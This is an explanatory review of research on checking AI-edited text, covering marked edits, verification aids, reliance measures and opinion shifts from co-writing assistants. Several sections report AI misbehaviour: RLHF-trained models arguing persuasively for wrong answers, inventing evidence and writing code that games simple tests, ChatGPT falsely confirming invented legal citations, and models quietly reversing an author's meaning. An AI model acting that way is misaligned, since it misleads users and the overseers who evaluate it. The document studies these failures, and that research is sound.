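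Newer models may also do better. The score rose from 14.7% for the tested version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, in March 2026. No DELEGATE-52 scores for later models appear to have been published. A newer benchmark for Office files, *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), reports both a score out of 100 and the result of a strict check. On each of the first four of its 50 easy tasks, the coding agent Codex scored 90 and failed the check. Users can't tell from an average score, even a high one, how many files they could send without repairs.

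### An editor that marks every change

DELEGATE-52 shows what can happen when nobody looks at the edits. An earlier paper also led by Philippe Laban, *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), tried to make every edit easy to see. It describes InkSync, a text editor in which a language model can only suggest changes. The researchers had surveyed 64 professionals, 80% of whom used chatbots for editing. Most copied the parts they liked into their own drafts by hand, and 17% said they took the chatbot's whole version.

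In InkSync, the model must return its suggestions as a list of executable edits rather than a new document. Each edit contains the exact words to replace and their replacements. For the sentence "Lets plan a trip too Paris", an edit would contain the whole sentence and a corrected copy. The software searches the document for the original words and discards the edit if it can't find them. Otherwise, it compares the two versions word by word, strikes out "Lets" and "too", and shows "Let's" and "to" in colour.

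The document changes only when the user accepts an edit, and the software then replaces only the listed words. The model can still suggest a change the user didn't ask for, such as "several requests", but that change will be marked. An editor could mark changes just as completely by letting the model rewrite the document and then comparing the two versions. In both designs, software works out the differences, so the marks don't depend on the model's description of its changes.

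InkSync users can request edits in a general chat, attach a comment to a selected passage, or ask for three to five alternative wordings. The tool also has "markers", which run in the background and each suggest one kind of correction, such as for typos or informal phrases. The researchers instructed the model to favor small edits over rewritten paragraphs, so that users could accept or reject each change separately. Users can also click a button to accept all the suggestions from a chat request at once.

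### Warn, verify and audit

A marked change can still be false. InkSync deals with this in three stages, which Laban and colleagues call warn, verify and audit.

The warning is based on the idea that a model can usually detect whether a statement is new to the document, even if it can't determine whether the statement is true. The model flags edits that add new information, and those edits appear with a warning beside the accept and dismiss buttons. The researchers took 100 edits that the model, GPT-4, had flagged and 100 that it hadn't, and labelled them without seeing the flags. Their labels matched the model's on 97.5% of the edits, and they described the five disagreements as borderline cases. Even if all five were new facts that the model had failed to flag, they would make up 5% of the unflagged edits in the sample.

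But the flag covers only added information. The model's instructions treat a reworded fact as a structural change, like a spelling correction. Changing "three written requests" to "several requests" would probably count as rewording, so the tenant would see the mark but no warning. A deleted sentence would also be marked without a warning, because it adds no information.

To verify a flagged edit, the user clicks a button and gets a short list of web searches. The user does the searching and decides whether the edit is right. Participants spent an average of 44 seconds on each verification.

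The audit takes place after editing, and a different person can do it. By then, InkSync has removed the marks, since it does so once the user has dealt with each edit. The audit view highlights all the text in the final document that came from the model, with new information in yellow and the rest in grey. It can highlight only text that is still there, so an auditor wouldn't see that the model had removed the line about the photographs.

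### Executable edits compared with plain chat

In the first InkSync study, participants had five minutes to edit each email from a fictional travel agency, making it professional and adding suggestions suited to the customer and destination. Each person used three of six interfaces. Fifty-five people took part, and the researchers analysed results from 52, excluding three whose sessions coincided with a service outage.

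| Interface | Errors and informal phrases left | Personalised suggestions added |
|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| Plain chat | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Markers only | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Comments and alternative wordings | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Chat with executable edits | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All InkSync's editing features | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The fairest test of executable edits compares the two chat interfaces. The one with executable edits did slightly better on both goals, but neither difference was statistically significant. The markers produced the clearest improvement in correctness, probably because they checked for errors automatically.

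Executable edits helped people work faster. To measure speed, the researchers tracked edit distance over time, meaning the number of characters by which the email differed from the original template. People with plain chat were slowest, even slower than those editing by hand, presumably because they had to move each suggestion into the email themselves. They also rated suggestions less easy to integrate (3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for chat with executable edits). However, edit distance also rises when a change makes the email worse.

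The study didn't measure whether people noticed unrequested changes, which is where marks should help most. The emails were also only 100 to 250 words long, so comparing two versions was fairly easy. A test closer to the tenant's situation would plant a few harmful changes in a long document and count how many people found them with and without marks.

Marks didn't guarantee accuracy either. About 15% of the emails written with a conversational feature contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of those edited by hand or with markers only. One email recommended a zoo that had closed in 2017. The conversational group included both plain chat and executable edits, so the difference concerns what the model contributed rather than how the interface displayed it.

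### The test with planted errors

The second study tested the warning, verification and audit stages with 35 people. The researchers secretly told the model to include subtle mistakes in about half of its suggestions so that there would be errors to find. The emails were about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which participants were unlikely to know well. All the suggestions appeared as marked, executable edits.

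| | Marks only | Marks with warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested, on average | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted, on average | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

When edits were only marked, people accepted more than three-quarters of the false suggestions, even though each was shown in colour and they had to decide whether to accept it. Adding warnings and verification nearly doubled the share they kept out, a statistically significant gain. According to the paper's introduction, people then accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits, but the number fell from 2.3 to 1.7, which is a drop of about a quarter.

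People still missed more than half of the false edits. The model suggested about six edits, half of them false, but people started only 2.1 verifications on average. Many suggestions went unchecked because verification was optional and people had five minutes to finish the email.

In a third task, participants audited an email that someone else had edited. When the first person had used warnings and verification, the two stages together prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits, more than three times the share with neither stage. Some of this gain must come from the extra time, because the auditors had five minutes set aside for checking. A second reader with an ordinary copy of the email might also have found some errors.

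These effects may differ in size in ordinary work. If everyone did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, participants had already practised once when they first saw the warnings. A system that is wrong half the time also gives people more reason to be suspicious than one that is usually right. The main results count only the false suggestions and don't show how many correct ones people rejected, so part of the improvement could come from greater caution about everything.

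### What marked changes leave out

The second study shows most clearly that people can see a change without knowing whether the new text is true. The tenant knows how many times she wrote to her landlord, but a friend checking her letter would see "several requests" marked as a change and have no reason to object.

Marks also can't show text that should be in the document but was never written. An editor would strike through the deleted line about the photographs, but it can't mark a missing safety complaint. Nor do marks show which part of a request the model failed to carry out. A tenant who reads only the coloured words after changing her deadline could overlook a sentence that still gives the old one, "in two weeks' time". When a model writes a letter from scratch, there is no earlier version, so every word is an insertion and the marks are useless.

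Large reorganisations can hide small changes. When a model sorts a ledger by type of expense, nearly every line moves. A simple comparison may mark most of the file as deleted and inserted again, and one altered amount would be hard to find among hundreds of moved entries. The DELEGATE-52 programs avoid this by matching entries regardless of their order. Laban and colleagues found that, on documents of similar length, general similarity measures based on matching characters or words had a correlation of only about 0.4 with these programs' specialised scores. The amount of coloured text is therefore a weak guide to how much the content has changed. An editor for ledgers could list the altered amounts separately, but someone would have to build a separate comparison for each kind of document.

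A long list of small changes can also be misleading. Suppose a model suggests changing "must" to "should" in the tenant's letter, "failed to repair" to "has not yet repaired", and "I will contact the council" to "I may contact the council". She might reasonably accept each change as more polite and end up with a letter that no longer warns the landlord of anything. Favoring small edits, as InkSync does, gives users more control over each one but leaves them with more decisions and no view of the combined effect.

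The effect is harder to see over several rounds, because each new set of marks shows only what has changed since the last accepted version. Comparing the latest letter with her original would show all the changes at once. If there are too many to follow, she can turn off the marks and read the finished letter from the beginning, as the landlord will.

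## Judging whether the output is right

Marking changes shows people which words are new, but they still have to decide whether those words are true. Liking a text, thinking it well written and judging whether it is true are different things, but studies of AI tools often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

### Satisfaction, quality and error detection

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord using her emails, and the letter says the boiler broke down on 3 March instead of 13 March. She may be satisfied because the job took a minute, and she and a solicitor may both rate the letter highly for its clear order and firm tone, without either of them noticing the wrong date. Researchers can use a questionnaire to collect both satisfaction, which is a feeling about the result, and quality ratings, which are overall judgements of it. To measure error detection, they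 need to know where the errors are, which usually means planting them or using tasks with known answers.

In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) studied 44 students who used a chatbot for a course project and had to say whether they would accept or adapt its suggestions, and why. Students who accepted suggestions were more satisfied than those who adapted them (average ratings of 4.63 and 4.14), but the two groups scored similarly on how critically they evaluated information (1.44 and 1.61, not a significant difference). Some students accepted a suggestion after comparing it with what they needed, while others changed one only to suit their audience. So how much someone edits is a poor guide to how carefully they have checked. Lee and Yu didn't count errors, so we can't tell from this study which group missed more of them.

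Satisfaction ratings can also rise while answers become more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After the training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. On marketplace tasks, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

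### Appropriate and warranted reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting an incorrect output overreliance and failing to accept a correct one underreliance. Researchers need to measure both, because a user can avoid either one entirely by rejecting or accepting everything. In Zheng and colleagues' smart-lock experiment, for example, clarifying questions increased acceptance of both correct and faulty recommendations, so a test with only correct ones would have made the questions look like a success.

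This measure compares people's decisions with the truth but doesn't account for their reasons. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that professional work needs a stricter standard. Two users may accept the same correct answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because the interface encouraged it. Both relied on it appropriately, but only the first had adequate grounds for doing so, which Karnatak and colleagues call warranted reliance.

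The two standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. A solicitor who checks a quotation against the official law report has good grounds for accepting it, but if the report contains a misprint, the behavioural measure counts that acceptance as overreliance.

Karnatak and colleagues set three conditions for a system that supports warranted reliance. It must show the limits of its competence in a way users can act on, let users inspect and challenge the basis of an output, and not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another.

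Karnatak and colleagues apply the conditions to *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which two lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the cases, one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. The court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm. The researchers don't excuse the lawyers, but they fault ChatGPT for giving no warning when it produced the citations or when the lawyer asked about them.

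Warranted reliance is harder to measure, because Karnatak and colleagues offer principles but no scoring method, and how much evidence is adequate depends on the situation. A person harmed by an error may also care little about why someone else accepted it. But the behavioural measure can make people look more discerning than they are. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time makes the appropriate decision 95% of the time, but will also accept the system's errors on tasks it does badly.

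### When checking is worth the effort

Finding out whether an output is correct takes time and effort, and isn't always worth it.

Let *p* be the chance that a statement is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *H* the harm an undetected error would do and *C* the verification cost. Someone who accepts the statement unchecked can expect to lose *pH* on average. Someone who checks it pays *C* and still misses some errors, so the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. Checking is the better choice when:

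*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the tenant's letter says that the law gives landlords a fixed number of days to repair a boiler. There is a 10% chance that the number is wrong, and a wrong number would cost her £100 in delay. She values her time at £15 an hour. Finding the rule herself would take 40 minutes, or £10, and would catch a wrong number 80% of the time. The check would save her £8 on average, which is less than the £10 it costs, so it isn't worth making. If the chatbot adds a link to the exact paragraph of the law, the same check takes four minutes, or £1, and is worth making.

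| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Harm to the person checking | Average saving | Verification cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 10% | 80% | £100 | £8.00 | £10 | No |
| Link to the paragraph | 10% | 80% | £100 | £8.00 | £1 | Yes |
| Link and a more accurate model | 1% | 80% | £100 | £0.80 | £1 | No |
| Link, checked by an adviser | 10% | 80% | £5 | £0.40 | £1 | No |

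In the third row, the model is better, so checking is again not worth the time. The tenant now expects to lose £1 from unchecked errors, compared with £3 before (£1 for the check and £2 for the errors it missed). She is better off, but nobody will catch the errors that remain.

The last row shows a problem with using the inequality as a guide to good practice. If a housing adviser has the chatbot write the letter for the tenant, an error still costs the tenant £100, but it costs the adviser perhaps £5 in embarrassment and extra work. An adviser who considered only that £5 would skip a check that saves the two of them £7 on average. The inequality identifies the checks worth making only if *H* includes the harm to everyone. The same problem arises when a clinician signs an AI-drafted message to a patient. Professional conscience can correct for this, and so can penalties like those in *Mata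 v. Avianca*, which make the person checking bear some of the harm. Karnatak and colleagues add that *C* also varies between people, because professionals differ in their time, expertise and access to authoritative databases.

Nobody knows *p* and *d* exactly, so users have to guess. Confident, fluent writing may lead them to underestimate the chance of an error, and they can also overestimate how likely a check is to catch one. Asking ChatGPT about its own citations took the lawyer almost no effort, but it was unlikely to expose the error.

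### How people respond to the cost of checking

Experiments repeatedly found that explanations of an AI system's answers didn't reduce overreliance, although researchers had hoped they would help people notice when the system was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that these explanations hadn't saved people enough work. For instance, checking an explanation of an answer about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, often without being aware of it.

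They tested this idea in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze as an explanation. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the line.

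The line made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance on 50 × 50 mazes, which are laborious to solve by hand. Written directions ("left, up, right…") contained the same information but were hard to follow, and people who had them overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

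The researchers also varied the reward, and people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one. This fits the objection about the housing adviser, since people seem to check less when they have little to lose from a mistake.

The researchers designed these explanations to expose every error, which most explanations don't do. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain nothing as obvious as a line through a wall, and may even make the answer more convincing.

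### Highlighting uncertain parts

Another way to make outputs easier to check is to show people where to look. A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates, so software can easily highlight the improbable ones. However, a low probability often means only that there were several good options. A programmer can give a variable any of a dozen sensible names, so each name is improbable even though none is a mistake. A model can also assign a high probability to something false.

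In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared these highlights with ones that predicted which tokens a programmer would need to change. They gave 30 programmers three short tasks, with ten minutes for each. Every task came with a flawed solution from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with predicted edits highlighted. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of code.

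| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked predicted edits than when they marked improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed weren't significant either. Both results are harder to interpret because the time limit cut off 44% of programmers with predicted edits and 70% in each of the other two conditions.

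The highlights influenced what people changed. Programmers edited or removed 65% of the tokens highlighted as predicted edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. One programmer ignored those highlights because there were so many.

The predictions were unusually good because the researchers had already asked other programmers to correct the same three solutions. They highlighted a token if at least four of six people had changed it. A real product would have to predict edits to code nobody has corrected yet, perhaps by learning from programmers' past changes. The study therefore shows how much good highlights might help, but not that software can produce them.

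Even good highlights may make the rest of the code look safe. In one task, the only predicted edit was an unnecessary "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test the researchers provided, but the program still handled one unusual input wrongly. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight submitted the faulty version, as did three of ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of eleven with no highlights. The highlight didn't clearly cause the mistake, but the three who made it after seeing the highlight submitted their code sooner than the other five. The groups are too small to show whether the highlight made programmers less careful.

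Some programmers also complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line. InkSync's warnings avoid part of this problem by including suggested web searches.

A system can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a question-answering system for professionals that began with about 50 reports and refused 40–70% of questions. Users took the refusals as a sign that the system wasn't very capable. After it gained access to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it refused fewer than 10%, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

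### Source links

A link to a source makes a statement easier to verify only if the source supports the statement. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study in which Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools that base their answers on retrieved documents. For between 17% and 33% of the questions, the tools' answers contained invented or unsupported content. Some answers cited sources that didn't exist, and others cited real sources that didn't support the claim.

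A lawyer can easily reject an invented case after searching for it and finding nothing, but a real case cited for the wrong point takes longer to check. The lawyer has to find the passage, work out whether it is part of the ruling or only a passing remark, confirm that it is still good law, and compare it with the statement in the answer. Checking only that the link opens is quick but can't detect this kind of error.

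Magesh and colleagues tested only the tools, so their figures don't measure how many errors lawyers would have caught. Newer versions may also make fewer errors. But a link to the exact passage should save more time than a link to a 60-page judgment, for the same reason that the line on the maze worked better than written directions.

### Reasoning laid out for the person checking it

Many models can write out the steps that lead to an answer. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested whether a clearer layout of these steps would help people find mistakes. Eighty people checked a model's answers to four math word problems. Two of the answers were correct and two were incorrect. If they judged an answer wrong, they wrote feedback and the model tried again.

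Forty-three participants saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other 37 saw the reasoning split into separate steps, each restating the facts it depended on, and could click to highlight the earlier steps behind a result. They rated their version significantly more useful (5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.4) and easier to use (6.1 compared with 5.7).

People who saw the new layout were no better at judging the answers. They correctly classified 62% as right or wrong, compared with 68% for people who saw the ordinary reasoning and 50% expected from guessing. Only 13 of the 37 people who saw the new layout recognised any of the wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 in the other group. The difference in overall accuracy wasn't significant, so the new layout may not have made people worse.

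Length may be part of the reason. The new format made responses about three times as long, partly because each step repeated information from earlier ones. Each step may have been easier to check, but there was more to read in total. If the researchers had asked only about usefulness and ease, their results would have favored the new layout.

### Training on human approval

Some models' errors may be harder to find than others', which the examples so far don't account for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers harder to detect. Most raters have limited time and overlook some errors, so a wrong answer that looks right can earn the same reward as a correct one.

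The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. This task used two reward systems, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second, the model wrote short programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

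| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training | All judgements that were wrong, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. In the second row, readers ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so people hadn't become lazier.

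The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people wrote to check it. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and an earlier model's program passed 58%, but the people checking them found the fault only in the earlier model's program.

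Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that rewarding human approval can encourage misleading answers, but dispute that the original study showed this happening under ordinary training.

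Problems in the training don't change how people judged the outputs, so the study still shows that readers can accept most of a model's wrong answers when the arguments are persuasive and time is short. Readers had three minutes, far too little to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But the percentages aren't a reliable estimate of what RLHF usually does, and the models are much older and smaller than current ones.

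One possible remedy is to have a model critique an output, listing what is wrong and where, before a person judges it. But the person then has to check the critique too, and a mistaken one could lead them to change something that was right. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues noted that most research on critiques and similar aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind people most need help with.

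### Why omissions are hard to see

Most of the aids above work from what the output contains, so they may not reveal what it leaves out. Software can't highlight a missing word or attach a source link to a claim the model never made, and an explanation of an answer usually covers only what the answer includes.

Omissions also take more work to find. Suppose the tenant's letter makes 12 statements based on 60 emails. If each statement links to its source, she can check them all in 12 short steps. To find out what is missing, she has to read all 60 emails and decide whether the letter should have mentioned each one. Even then, she will miss omissions she doesn't recognise as important. If she mentioned a faulty carbon monoxide alarm in one email but doesn't realise how serious it is, she can reread that email and still think the letter is complete.

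People sometimes notice that an answer has too little information. Some of Lee and Yu's students asked the chatbot for more examples or wanted to know whether it had told them enough. It is harder to notice that one important item is missing from an answer that looks complete.

Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a medical benchmark by Gringras that tests whether models cause harm by withholding help. It covers 60 clinical situations, with ten responses from each of six models. In one case, a psychiatrist who asked how to safely reduce a medication dose received detailed guidance, while a patient with the same problem received only a general referral. The patient can see that the answer is short but cannot know what the psychiatrist was told. In a comparison of 22 situations across five models, questions presented as coming from a physician also received more complete guidance than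 the same questions from a patient.

When a physician concluded that a response had caused harm by leaving something out, a language model acting as judge found no such harm 73% of the time, and agreement between the two was barely better than chance. A model asked to critique an output could therefore miss the same gaps, although it might do better if it had the source documents and a list of required contents.

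People can use such a list themselves. They start with what the text ought to contain and look for each item in the output, which is the reverse of following a source link. The tenant could list the breakdown date, her three requests, the photographs and any safety complaints before opening the chatbot's letter. The list will help only with things she remembers to include, so she might ask a housing adviser what else belongs on it.

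## Whether an edited draft still expresses its author

A speaker who needs a retirement toast for Taylor can confirm that a model's draft is correct to say Taylor plays golf. But suppose the draft also says that Taylor taught everyone to be patient, which had never occurred to the speaker. After rewriting a joke, cutting a sentence and rereading the toast, the speaker decides to keep the line about patience and is satisfied with a toast they wouldn't have written.

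The draft may have put into words something the speaker already felt, so that editing brought the output closer to what they intended. Or the speaker may have picked up the thought from the draft, so that their intention moved closer to the output. The finished toast is the same in both cases, and the speaker is equally happy with it.

### From approval to meaning

It is natural to argue that the speaker edited the toast and approved it, so it says what the speaker meant. The argument needs three premises:

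1. The speaker noticed everything in the draft that differed from what they meant.
2. They changed everything they noticed.
3. What they meant stayed the same while they read and edited.

A speaker's approval of a draft is also stronger evidence that it says what they mean if they reject more of the drafts that don't. Suppose half of a model's drafts say what the speaker means, and the speaker approves 95% of those. If the speaker also approves 80% of the other drafts, an approved draft has a 54% chance of saying what they mean, compared with 50% before approval. If they approve only 20% of the others, the chance rises to 83%.

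### How much people change

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their views. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

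Participants changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own, even though they had already finished writing theirs. In about half of those cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

The low rate of editing could mean that the drafts were accurate. To find out what the paragraphs conveyed, the researchers showed them to 10,017 readers who didn't know which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, readers judged the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

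This comparison treats the writer's own paragraph as the standard, but people can express themselves badly. Someone who has a firm opinion but writes hesitantly would also seem more confident in an AI paragraph that stated their opinion accurately. The agreement ratings, which participants gave before either paragraph existed, would be a better standard for how extreme their opinions were.

Writers may also notice a distortion and accept it in return for clearer prose, contrary to the second premise. Röttger and colleagues warned some of 669 new writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning didn't reliably change how often they edited or which version they preferred, so the researchers concluded that ignorance of this tendency is unlikely to explain writers' choices. But a writer can know about the tendency and still miss it in a particular paragraph, so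 the first premise may be the false one.

How much people edit also depends on how well the draft reads. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit research paper abstracts. Some were the published originals and others came from GPT-4o. Editors could earn a bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their version. The researchers measured edit distance in characters.

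| Abstract and what editors knew | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 characters | 73.0% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 characters | 70.6% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 characters | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 characters | 77.3% |

When editors didn't know the source, they changed AI-written abstracts by about 63 characters less on average than human-written ones. They also rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable, and people edited less when they found an abstract readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience helps people recognise the peculiarities of AI writing, while less experienced editors mistake fluency for quality.

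More editing doesn't necessarily bring a text closer to what someone means. The editors in this experiment were working on other people's research, so they had no findings of their own to express, and none of the differences in acceptance were statistically significant. But the experiment does show that people may edit a draft lightly because its prose is smooth or because they are inexperienced editors, so light editing isn't good evidence that the draft matched someone's intention.

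### Post-editing for personal style

Writers might do better with style, since they know how they sound. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied post-editing, or revising a machine-made draft by hand until it is fit for use. Each of their 81 participants chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology, and listed a few details for each. For some, they then received a draft of about 150 words from an OpenAI model and spent at least two minutes making it sound like them. They wrote the others alone.

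The researchers measured style with a program that learned to tell authors apart. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts with lists *a* and *b* is:

sim(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and falls as the styles diverge.

Editing raised the drafts' similarity to the participant's unaided writing by 0.55 standard deviations and lowered their similarity to the model's writing by 0.41. The drafts also moved more towards the editor's own style than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the text sound more human. One participant replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man".

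The edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participant's own, by 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled their editors' unaided writing. Participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and their ratings correlated at only 0.24 with the program's measurements.

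The participants weren't necessarily wrong. Nobody did the same task both ways, so the program might compare someone's wedding vows with their letter of apology. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have understated how much the edited drafts sounded like their editors. The program may also count habits that people don't consider part of their style. The person hearing the vows might be a better judge, but the study didn't ask any recipients.

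### Changes of style and changes of meaning

A change in wording alters the meaning if someone could reasonably agree with one version and disagree with the other. Replacing "cozy" with "comfortable" usually changes only the style. Removing "perhaps" from a conclusion changes the meaning, because someone may believe a thing is possible without believing it is true.

Both kinds of change appear in Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. In their main study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They then split the 55 into 27 who had relied heavily on the model and 28 who had generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who had generated none.

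Heavy users of AI said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without AI. Baumler and colleagues' participants mostly didn't notice such a loss of style, perhaps because they had spent time editing specifically for style.

The share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI, which was the clearest sign of a change in meaning. But random assignment determined only who had access to the model, and people with access chose how much to use it. Those without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway.

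Abdulhai and colleagues compared student and AI edits of the same 86 essays, which students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and comments, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

The models changed the style considerably even when asked for minimal edits. They used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

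They sometimes changed the meaning too. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which the new reason contradicts. It also removed "perhaps" and added that the cars could be acceptable once America could introduce them efficiently.

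How often this happens is harder to determine. The researchers represented each essay as a list of numbers intended to capture its meaning, and found that the models' revisions moved further than the students' and mostly in the same direction. But these numbers also depend on wording, so some of the movement may reflect changes in style. The models were also told to correct only the grammar, yet were given an expert's comments on the argument. That conflict can't explain everything, because emotional language increased even more without the comments.

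The models' edits show what changes an author would have to catch, but no student reviewed them, so they don't show what authors approve. The student might have spotted the reversed reason, which no one requested, but could more easily have missed that "perhaps" was gone.

### When the writer's opinion moves

Even a writer who catches every difference may have changed their mind by the time they approve the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers set the assistant to favour social media for one group and to criticise it for the other.

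People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alo­ne to argue that it was good, and those whose assistant criticised social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they hadn't accepted everything it suggested. The effect was smaller among people who took longer, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

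In a survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the other direction with the critical one. These effects are small and may not have lasted, since the survey came soon after the writing. But because people were assigned at random, the suggestions probably caused the shifts.

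Few participants recognised the assistant's bias. Of those who shared its opinion, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

To study how such influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026, *Reactive Writers*) interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions arrived before the participants had worked out their own ideas, and they began judging the suggestions instead, then developed ideas that had come from the assistant. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything. This is the same reasoning as inferring that a draft says what its author means because the author approved it.

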